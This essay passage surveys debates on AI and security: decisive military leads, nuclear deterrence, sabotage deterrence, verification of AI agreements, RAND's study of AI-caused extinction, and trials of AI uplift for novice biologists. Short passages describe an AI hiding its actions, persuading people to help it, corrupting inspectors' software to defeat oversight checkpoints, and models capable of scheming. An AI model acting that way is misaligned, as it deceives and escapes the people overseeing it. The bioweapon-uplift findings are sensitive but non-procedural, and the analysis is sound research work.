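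The military value of a lead of a few months depends on the speed of progress. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military advances in less than a decade, or roughly ten years' worth every year. At that rate, a state would need a lead of two or three years to open a technological gap as large as the one in the Gulf War, which fits his own estimate. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies routinely face opponents whose equipment is newer by that much. His claim that mere months could be decisive therefore needs a different argument, which is that the first superintelligence might hack well enough to shut down a rival's forces before anyone built a new weapon.

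Even *AI 2027* assumes that bottlenecks would slow AI progress considerably. In March 2027, the scenario's fictional company OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this would only about double the overall pace of AI progress, since each extra programmer helps less than the last and much of the progress comes from more computing power. METR tentatively found a similar speed-up at Anthropic in 2026, though only on well-defined tasks. Progress later becomes explosive in the scenario because models also take over deciding which experiments to run.

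### From better models to usable weapons

In his chapter, James Fearon grants that AGI might have brilliant ideas about drone swarms, for example, but asks who would build the swarms. Somebody has to set up factories and settle thousands of small questions about design and production, and then an army has to decide how to use the drones. The people involved want different things and keep information to themselves. More intelligence doesn't remove these conflicts, and some results in economics show that no procedure for combining people's preferences can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once.

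Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories, and that the leading state's economy will grow by tens of percent a year until it can produce billions of drones. He allows up to a decade for that. Although this would be fast for an economy, it would give a frightened rival with nuclear weapons and spies a long time to respond.

The 2026 war with Iran tested a technological edge more recently than the Gulf War did, with a different result. As Ferguson notes, AI helped American forces hit a great many targets very fast, but Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and as of June the US Navy could not reopen it without unacceptable losses. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its technology was surely more than a few years behind. Advanced AI might have found a way to deal with the mines. But the war shows that a state can destroy an enemy's forces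 without making it obey, and a decisive advantage requires both.

Cyberattacks don't require factories, so they are the quickest route from a better model to power. Anthropic's Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on because of its reputation for security. According to Ferguson, Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months. For at least part of that time, the United States had a hacking tool that China lacked, and China's armed forces continued to function. This is a weak test, because Mythos is far from superintelligence and no one has reported that Washington tried to disarm anyone with it.

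Hacking usually favors the attacker, who needs to find only one flaw while the defender has to find them all. But an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to disable every weapon, because the defender needs only one that works. Fearon adds that a hacked command system would eventually recover, so the attacker would also have to bomb the weapons or topple the government before then. He thinks uncertainty about hidden break-ins could even be a mild force for peace, because generals who don't trust their own systems will hesitate to start complicated operations. But he thinks a country that could clear its own networks of intruders while crippling its opponent's would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

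### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to one state gaining decisive power through AI, because they let a weak country punish a strong one without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. In an earlier age a determined great power could have overrun it, but now nobody dares to invade. By the same reasoning, a state whose economy AI had made ten times larger still could not march into Beijing or Moscow. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that second-strike forces are central to keeping the superpowers from total war. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called nuclear deterrence the ultimate check on power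 that comes from AI.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. In his account, better sensors would find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage the nuclear weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to destroy an entire force. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of destroying all ten. In the other 40 percent of cases, at least one submarine survives, and one can be enough to destroy several cities. Even if the attacker's chance against each submarine is 99 percent, retaliation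 remains possible about 10 percent of the time.

| Attacker's chance against each submarine | Chance that at least one survives, if the outcomes are independent | Chance that at least one survives, if all ten share the same fate |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 40 percent | 5 percent |
| 99 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |

The last column shows what happens if the submarines have a common flaw. A new sensor might pick up a trace that every boat of the class leaves in the water, or an AI might break the code that carries their orders. Whatever exposes one submarine then exposes all ten, so the attacker needs to get lucky only once. This nearly happened when John Walker, an American sailor, sold the Soviet Union the keys to the US Navy's coded messages for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985. Some countries have little protection even without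 a common flaw. Britain depends entirely on submarines and may have only one on patrol, so an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying it would leave Britain a 5 percent chance of retaliating.

The best protection against a flaw shared by all of a state's nuclear weapons is to have different kinds. A sensor that finds submarines does nothing against bombers in the air or missiles on trucks. Fearon lists further possibilities, such as decoys, orbiting weapons and Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that might wait on the seabed. A colleague suggested to him that if submarines could be detected anywhere in the oceans, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal. A government that feared perfect missile defense might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, much as smugglers already get large quantities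 of drugs past customs.

Missile defense would have to be extraordinarily good to stop any missiles that survived. If one submarine fired 80 warheads and the defense had an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each, at least one would get through about 98 percent of the time.

The attacker would also have to know its odds of success. Since nobody can rehearse such a strike, the 95 percent in the example would come from an untested simulation, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could make that figure reliable. He draws partly on the RAND analyst Edward Geist, who argues that enough decoys may make it impossible for any computer to combine the data from all the necessary sensors.

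Fearon complains that debates about AGI can turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go along. Each time someone proposes a defense, someone else can imagine an AI that defeats it. He admits he would have no answer if an enemy's AI could brainwash the people in charge of the missiles, though he suspects everyone would then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons. His complaint is fair, but it is also possible to make convenient assumptions in favor of the defense. Fearon assumes that a threatened government will notice the danger, believe it and respond well, which governments don't always do.

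Those who believe in a decisive lead have a stronger argument about how long countermeasures would take. A country can disconnect computers and scatter decoys within months, but if its submarines suddenly became easy to find, replacing them would take a decade or more. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a successful first strike for a while, and that rushing to restore the ability to retaliate would carry its own risks. He thinks a deliberate attack would be unlikely even then, because no gain would justify the risk, and he worries more about a crisis in which two governments each fear that the other will strike first.

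His argument also allows for AI to give a state large advantages short of total dominance. It applies only to the nine countries with nuclear weapons and whichever allies they would really fight for. AI could still help one power seize territory that its opponent wouldn't risk nuclear war over. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces nearby. A country without nuclear weapons or a reliable protector would lack that protection, and if the leading state's advantage grew large enough, several such countries might build a bomb.

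### Starting a war over a false belief

A war over AI could start if a leader believes, even wrongly, that a rival will soon gain a decisive lead. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's coauthors, argues that if everybody expects America to get superintelligence three months before China, Beijing may have to choose between giving up and doing something dramatic, such as bombing American data centers.

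Karl Mueller calls such an act a preventive attack, one that a government launches because it expects to be weaker later. He points out that for this to happen, AI must give a leader a motive to attack, and deterrence must then fail. Discussions of AI usually focus on the motive, although large wars have always been rare despite the many hostile governments. China might also lack the motive, because it could let the Americans pay for the breakthroughs, copy them, and rely on being better at using them. But desperate governments have attacked stronger enemies before, as Japan did in 1941.

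Ferguson thinks the danger is closer than most experts believe. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and suspects that China may act against Taiwan before America can use its lead in AI. China might not need to invade. It could start collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to stop it, with the aim of gaining control of the island's chip factories. This is a guess about Xi Jinping's thinking, and Ferguson offers little direct evidence for it. A forced takeover could also destroy the factories China hoped to gain.

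Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess how far their rivals have got. She concludes that a faster race might be safer if it is open enough for each side to follow the other's progress. She also thinks AGI could calm crises by predicting how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

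The "missile gap" supports part of her argument. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the government built more of its own. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful. This ended the scare in Washington, but it also exposed Nikita Khrushchev's bluff, and many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to compensate for the Soviet shortfall. Better information reassures a government only if the news is good. If China could see exactly how far ahead America was, and believed the lead would be decisive, it might become more desperate.

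Kreps's argument also depends on outsiders being able to see test results and the scale of training, but AI companies keep their strongest models and much of their research private.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. Companies used to hold finished models back for months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Three leading companies stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs caused a sudden stock market crash in 2010. Aschenbrenner shares some of this worry. He wants America to have a lead of two years instead of two months so that it can pause for six months if its AI looks unsafe. That plan works only if the rival believes the pause is real and doesn't take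 the two-year lead as a reason to attack.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a response to these fears in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs a center for AI safety research, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter any state from trying.

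Sabotage might start with spies or hackers quietly spoiling a training run. If that failed, a rival could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center or its power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think much of this capability already exists, so MAIM partly describes the current situation. To make it stable, governments would tell each other what responses to expect and build data centers far from cities. Hendrycks and colleagues also take seriously the danger that a superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence by producing weapons that find submarines or stop missiles. A trailing government would therefore have a strong reason to act early.

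MAIM is attractive because it gives a frightened government an option short of war. It also discourages racing, because both sides slow down. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM calls for attacking a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone. A closer precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, after which Iraq pursued the bomb more secretly and on a larger scale.

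An attempt to build superintelligence may be harder to recognize than a reactor, because the data center that trains a dangerous model can also serve ordinary customers. The decisive advance could even be an algorithm short enough to fit in a notebook. A government might therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or bomb a company that was only developing a commercial product if it doesn't.

Even with perfect spying, a state would have to define what would trigger the sabotage. The automation of research is gradual, with no clear event comparable to a nuclear test. The United States could reasonably claim that doubling one company's pace was not a bid for dominance, and China could reasonably claim that it was. Mueller explains that red lines are awkward in general because a precise one lets the opponent go right up to it, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away,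 and because leaders dislike limiting their own options.

Sabotage could also escalate. In *AI 2027*, the United States tries to cripple China's AI project with cyberattacks, but they do no serious damage because China has already disconnected its main data centers from outside networks. Both governments then move forces around Taiwan. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become hard to sabotage, MAIM will depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which it calls dangerously unstable. Companies ought to make their projects hard to sabotage, since the same measures keep out thieves and terrorists. Mueller notes that a country can't make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival.

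Threats of retaliation may not deter saboteurs either. A government that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI project in exchange for destroying its rival's more advanced one. If the sabotage is secret, the victim may not know whom to punish.

### Limits that rivals could check

An agreement would be safer than mutual sabotage if each side could tell whether the other was keeping it. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty fanciful, arguing that any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign one will also see how much it could gain by breaking it. Security scholars also tend to be doubtful, mostly for other reasons.

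Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can count missiles in silos without learning much else, and they can visit a nuclear power plant without discovering how a country's tanks work. Military and civilian AI look alike and run on the same machines, so an inspector who saw enough to confirm a country's compliance would also see its military and commercial secrets. NIPP, an American nuclear strategy think tank, also calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap. Across arms control as a whole, nearly 40 percent of agreements have no oversight, and verified compliance has been declining for thirty years, according to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden.

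Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, for instance by requiring special chips or a digital watermark. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar by accident when they put nuclear missiles in hardened underground silos but launched satellites from open pads, which made the missiles easier to count. Companies might join the cartel to keep access to government contracts. Chemical firms similarly supported the chemical weapons ban partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

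A cheater can leave off the watermark, so the cartel would still need audits, which bring back the problem of secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also say their plan could work only if a cheater's advantage was limited and couldn't stay secret for long, so they can't use it to answer someone who expects a decisive lead.

Others think verification is more feasible if it focuses on chips. Brundage points out that a few companies make the most advanced chips, large data centers are hard to hide, and a chip can do only so many calculations a second. Inspectors could therefore ask a country to account for most of its computing power without reading every line of code. Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, including Brundage, argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that verification may be workable, though proving that a country is not doing something is harder than proving that it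 is. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could ban particular uses if they agreed on exactly what the ban covered and could check one another's compliance.

The computer scientist Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, tests the idea on a modest agreement under which the United States and China could keep training AI systems but would announce any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. He takes his warnings from nuclear history. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than numbers from seismologists, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

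Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. For example, American inspectors might ask for records of how a Chinese data center used its chips. The records would help show whether China had hidden a training run, but they would also show how quickly it could mobilize computing power in a war. AI would make such clues easier to piece together, perhaps years later. China might therefore hand over less. American senators might then say the agreement can't be verified and demand more access, which would make China even more suspicious.

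He wants engineers to design monitoring that shows inspectors the fact they need without revealing the secrets around it, and both countries to test the methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban. Long before that much time passes, the size of a training run may stop being a good measure of a model's abilities, because better algorithms get more out of each chip and models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer after training.

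Daley also identifies what is probably the deepest obstacle, which is that a country that expects its lead to last has no reason to warn its rival. Limits on AI are therefore easiest to agree on when nobody believes in a decisive advantage, so the outcome of the argument over Aschenbrenner's five steps helps to determine whether states can agree on them.

Ferguson nevertheless thinks the time is right for a détente like that of the 1970s. The Soviets refused to discuss limits until they had caught up, but he argues that China needs an agreement now because it is behind and vulnerable, and that the United States needs one because it spends more on interest than on defense and can't afford another arms race. Both governments might still prefer to wait, China until it is in a stronger position and the United States until it has won. Ferguson is more convincing when he proposes that the two countries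 jointly keep models as dangerous as Mythos away from everyone else. Fearon sees a similar common interest in stopping small groups from using AGI to make biological and chemical weapons. Such an agreement would not require either country to give up its position against the other.

Some of the people who popularized the idea of a decisive lead in AI now favor a deal between the United States and China. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a follow-up by Daniel Kokotajlo's team in which the two countries agree to prevent runaway AI research and verify that both comply. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years.

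### What evidence would settle it

Outsiders can measure some of what is in dispute. The simplest measure is how long rivals take to match the best American model. If the delay stays at several months while AI does a growing share of the research, the idea of a runaway leader will look weaker. If it grows to two or three years, it will match the gap that Aschenbrenner compares to the Gulf War. Another measure is whether faster AI research speeds up anything outside the laboratory. A new missile or submarine that went from idea to service in one year instead of fifteen would be strong evidence against Fearon's view of factories and armies.

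The most important evidence is secret. Navies practice hunting each other's submarines, and they would know early if AI had begun to make the hunts easy. The public might learn of it from what governments bought. Britain keeps its whole nuclear force on submarines, and would be unlikely to continue if its admirals thought submarines were becoming easy to find. A sudden British interest in truck-launched missiles or bombers would suggest that they thought so.

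Even with all this evidence, a president who ordered a disarming strike would be relying on untested odds. That is a strong reason for a leader who is ahead not to strike, but it may be less persuasive to one who believes the country is about to lose everything.

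## Whether AI could cause human extinction, and whether the odds can be estimated

The claim that AI could cause human extinction goes much further than the claim that a country could use it to dominate the world. Most of the security specialists IST surveyed put the probability of extinction below 1 percent. Some skeptics doubt that any AI could kill everyone, however capable it became. Others think nobody can know, and object to the percentages AI experts give for the risk.

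### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, probably the most detailed attempt by security researchers to work out how AI might cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started out as skeptics. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for scenarios that would prove them wrong. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They didn't count a disaster as extinction if the survivors could eventually revive the species.

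They concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Lili Xia and colleagues, who study nuclear winter, estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would leave roughly three billion alive.

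Engineered diseases were a more plausible route to extinction. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 percent lethality, and that an AI could help spread them around the world quickly. The AI would have difficulty reaching people who isolated themselves once they understood what was happening. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and the influenza pandemic killed nobody there, while neighboring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population.

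Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move toward the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and some stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere for people to live. An AI would have to arrange this without international monitors noticing. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling such deliberate warming a "true extinction threat". Nuclear weapons were the least able to cause extinction, which is an odd result for a field that learned to think about the end of the world by studying them.

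### Why the last few thousand are the hardest

A catastrophe that killed ten million people would kill about one person in 800. Extinction would require killing nearly everyone else too, and Vermeer estimates that the minimum population needed for humanity to recover is a few thousand.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 83 million |
| 99.99 percent | 830,000 |
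| 99.9999 percent | 8,300 |

A pathogen that went from killing 99 percent of people to killing 99.99 percent would have to kill another 82 million. Those people would disproportionately be isolated or resistant to the disease, such as islanders, submarine crews, people with unusual immune systems, and people with remote cabins and plenty of food. The pathogen would already have failed to kill them, so an AI trying to cause extinction would probably need another method.

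Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as its objective and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories. It would also have to persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep running without human maintenance as civilization collapsed. Today's data centers depend on power station crews, repair technicians and a long supply chain for chips, so an AI that killed most of humanity now would soon stop running. Better robots would reduce that dependence, so it can't be relied on to protect people in 2050.

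The team did not dismiss the danger. Vermeer thinks it is plausible that someone will create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, since companies are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen models capable of scheming. He says it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone. The findings only partly supported the team's original hypothesis, which makes the study more credible than if three skeptics had confirmed what they already believed.

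The study's most questionable assumption is that an AI would need extinction as its objective. Hunters in nineteenth-century America killed passenger pigeons to sell them, and helped wipe out a species that had numbered in the billions and ranged over half a continent. Many AI safety researchers fear that an AI pursuing another goal could similarly take over land and energy that people need. The comparison is limited because pigeons could not hide in bunkers or organize a defense, but it does show that a species can die out without anyone planning it, and that large numbers and a wide range protect a species less than one might expect.

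*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, raises a different objection. It argues that an AI that controlled the world could order some people to make weapons under a false pretext and use them on the rest. The AI would also have no deadline, so it could leave the last people on remote islands for a century before killing them. This is a good reply to the argument about scattered survivors, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control and that no human army or rival AI can challenge it. The dispute is then about whether AI could take and keep control, which RAND's study of three routes to extinction was not designed to settle.

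Most security experts would expect people to stop such an AI long before then. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this reasoning the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. RAND's greenhouse gas scenario has many possible checkpoints, because somebody must order the raw materials, run the plants and measure the air. If inspectors had an independent one-in-three chance of noticing the plot at each of ten stages, it would go unnoticed about 2 percent of the time. But an AI that had corrupted the inspectors' software might defeat all ten checks at once, just as one broken code could expose a whole fleet of submarines.

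### Whether laboratory skill keeps novices out

Of the threats in RAND's study, disease is the one that already worried security experts, because terrorists could use it without help from a rogue AI. Twenty-five people, most of them specialists in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, answered IST's optional questions on this subject. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 33 percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that somebody would develop a biological weapon, and another 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years. Only 12 percent thought AI was unlikely ever to do so. The first two groups together make up 70 percent of respondents, or about 17 people.

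The panel was much more concerned about biology than chemistry. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned that AI would make it harder to keep useful biological research from serving weapons makers, compared with 41 percent for chemical research. Unlike a chemical agent, a pathogen reproduces, so a disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it. Respondents generally accepted that AI can design pathogens but disagreed about how much that matters. One called this ability "neat and exciting and scary", but far less important than being able to grow, store and spread a pathogen. Another warned against reading "today's limits into tomorrow's capabilities".

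The first of these respondents appealed to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, has argued that a lack of it held back even well-funded government programs. The usual example among terrorists is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, trained scientists and years to work, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, studied the cult in detail and found that it struggled much more with biological weapons than with chemical ones. Skeptics doubt that a chatbot could help an untrained person succeed where groups like this failed.

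The best direct test is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without some of the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

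Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The people with AI did a little better on the intermediate steps. A larger share of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 percent managed to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI found AI less helpful as the weeks went on.

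With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Within its margin of error, AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, but its range still included no effect. The result is evidence against a dramatic effect from that summer's models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

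It also does not show that people failed because they lacked manual skill. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to make some choices on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made the manual work look very hard. But only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

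The models had often given bad advice, and in their reanalysis Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. AI still failed to help much in the 2025 trial, but the trial is now a worse guide to what would happen today, because newer models can give better advice even if people's hands-on skills don't improve.

Some biologists think the importance of tacit knowledge was exaggerated from the start. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates routine laboratory work, which people learn in weeks or months, from the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. It argues that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the routine skills. These skills are common, since American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. That figure can also be reassuring, because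 if so many people could already do the routine work and almost none have tried to make a weapon, a shortage of skill was never the main thing preventing attacks. Few people want to cause a plague, and AI does not obviously change that, though it would give more of those few a chance of succeeding.

Tests on a computer show much larger effects than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and that AI working by itself often did better than novices using it. Almost 90 percent of the participants had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for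 recreating a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute had also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI's help. That finding came from internal studies, and the quoted sentence doesn't include how many novices would have succeeded without AI. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the best models outperform human experts by as much as 90 percent at troubleshooting experiments, a skill relevant to the expert judgment that Jia and colleagues consider the real barrier.

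Focusing on novices may also be a mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several attempts to use its models for research that could have supported biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the users were scientists. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes one who sought help with a grant application for experiments that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. A terrorist would be unlikely to apply for a grant, and this may have been an unwise but ordinary research project. Still, a trained biologist who saves a year by using AI could be more dangerous than a student who learns to grow cells six days sooner.

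This evidence makes an AI-assisted outbreak considerably more plausible than it was in 2024, but it supports the case for extinction much less. A small group that made one deadly pathogen could conceivably kill millions, but RAND's extinction scenario required several nearly perfect pathogens and then a way to reach everyone who had gone into hiding.

### Percentages without cases

Vermeer's team did not estimate how likely any of this was, and he doubts that such estimates are useful for policy. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, there was what Gunitsky called a bidding war over the odds of doom. The head of alignment science at Anthropic offered 10 percent, and others cited 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, 20 for Elon Musk and 10 to 25 for Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Nate Soares, whom Jon Bateman interviewed for a Carnegie Endowment podcast, argues that AI has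 already put humanity on a path to extinction unless governments act together quickly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who give such odds are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Gunitsky objects that these figures confuse risk with uncertainty, a distinction the economist Frank Knight made famous in 1921. An insurer faces risk. It doesn't know which drivers will crash this year, but it has records of millions of drivers and can predict fairly well how many will. Someone with no such records faces uncertainty. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so there are no past cases to count, and Gunitsky thinks putting a percentage on extinction creates an "illusion of precision". He doesn't object to the numbers if everyone understands that they express personal confidence.

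RAND researchers faced the same problem in a 2024 assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security. They examined six dangers, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and AI, and promised estimates of likelihood only "where feasible". Counting asteroids and dating craters helps scientists estimate the risk of an impact, but nobody can do anything comparable for AI. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) also stresses deep uncertainty, although it collects experts' judgments of likelihood.

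The usual reply is that people who refuse to state the odds act on them anyway. Suppose a government could halve the chance of a powerful new model killing everyone by delaying it for six months, at a cost of $100 billion. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when setting safety rules. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion, and the delay would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were higher than about one in 22,000. An official who rejects the delay, even without ever mentioning a probability, must believe that the danger is smaller than that, that the delay would help less, or that the usual value placed on a life is wrong.

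Vermeer's own conclusion is hard to reach without some estimate of the odds. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That is sensible if the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 but reckless if it is one in three. He would surely not accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for better medicine, so he must have some rough upper limit on the odds in mind.

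But people can reasonably put a rough limit on a probability without being able to give a precise number. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black, which suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they expect more than 30. No single set of odds fits both choices. These people prefer bets whose odds they know, and Ellsberg did not think that made them irrational.

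Gunitsky's critics should admit that the calculation about the six-month delay assumes a delay would halve the danger, which is as much a guess as the size of the danger itself. Anyone who also counts future generations can justify spending almost any amount on almost any threat that isn't impossible. Gunitsky asks only for more discussion, which costs little. For more expensive measures, an official could use a range of probabilities, say from one in 10,000 to one in ten, and ask which measures would be worth taking at both ends. Watching for new diseases probably would be, since it helps against natural ones too. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would be much harder to defend at the low end.

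### What past false alarms can show

Security experts often rely on history when they have no statistics. Many have seen predicted disasters fail to happen throughout their careers, and they suspect threat inflation, the overstating of a danger, often to the benefit of those who describe it. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but even now only nine do. In 2008 a congressional commission predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, but no attack resembling what it feared took place. That missed forecast is relevant to biological weapons experts' prediction that AI will raise the risk within three years.

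Skeptics' favorite example is cyberwar, since it also involves software. Two RAND researchers announced in 1993 that it was coming. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail passenger trains or contaminate a city's water. Since then Russian hackers have cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours, and in 2017 they released a program called NotPetya that did some $10 billion of damage around the world. These attacks were serious but killed few people, if any.

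False alarms can also do great harm. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because its leaders wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. A war to stop a rival's imagined superintelligence would be a similar mistake, against a country that could retaliate.

But a list of warnings that proved wrong leaves out the dangers that too few people warned about. Western governments knew little about the size of the Soviet biological weapons program until a scientist defected in 1989. Some warnings also prove wrong partly because people act on them. Kennedy's fear of proliferation, for example, helped produce a 1968 treaty that persuaded many countries not to build the bomb. And no list of past warnings could include a correct one about human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

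Even if every past warning was a false alarm, there can still be a fair chance that the next one is right. Suppose historians agreed on 20 comparable warnings of technological catastrophe and found that none had come true. Pierre-Simon Laplace's standard rule for estimating a chance from so few cases gives the next warning about a 1 in 22 chance of being right. To be reasonably confident that the chance was below 1 percent, the historians would need about 300 warnings, all of them false. So the record can justify doubting an estimate of 50 percent, but it can't by itself support the belief that extinction is less likely than 1 percent. That belief needs other reasons, such as RAND's argument about how hard it is to kill everyone.

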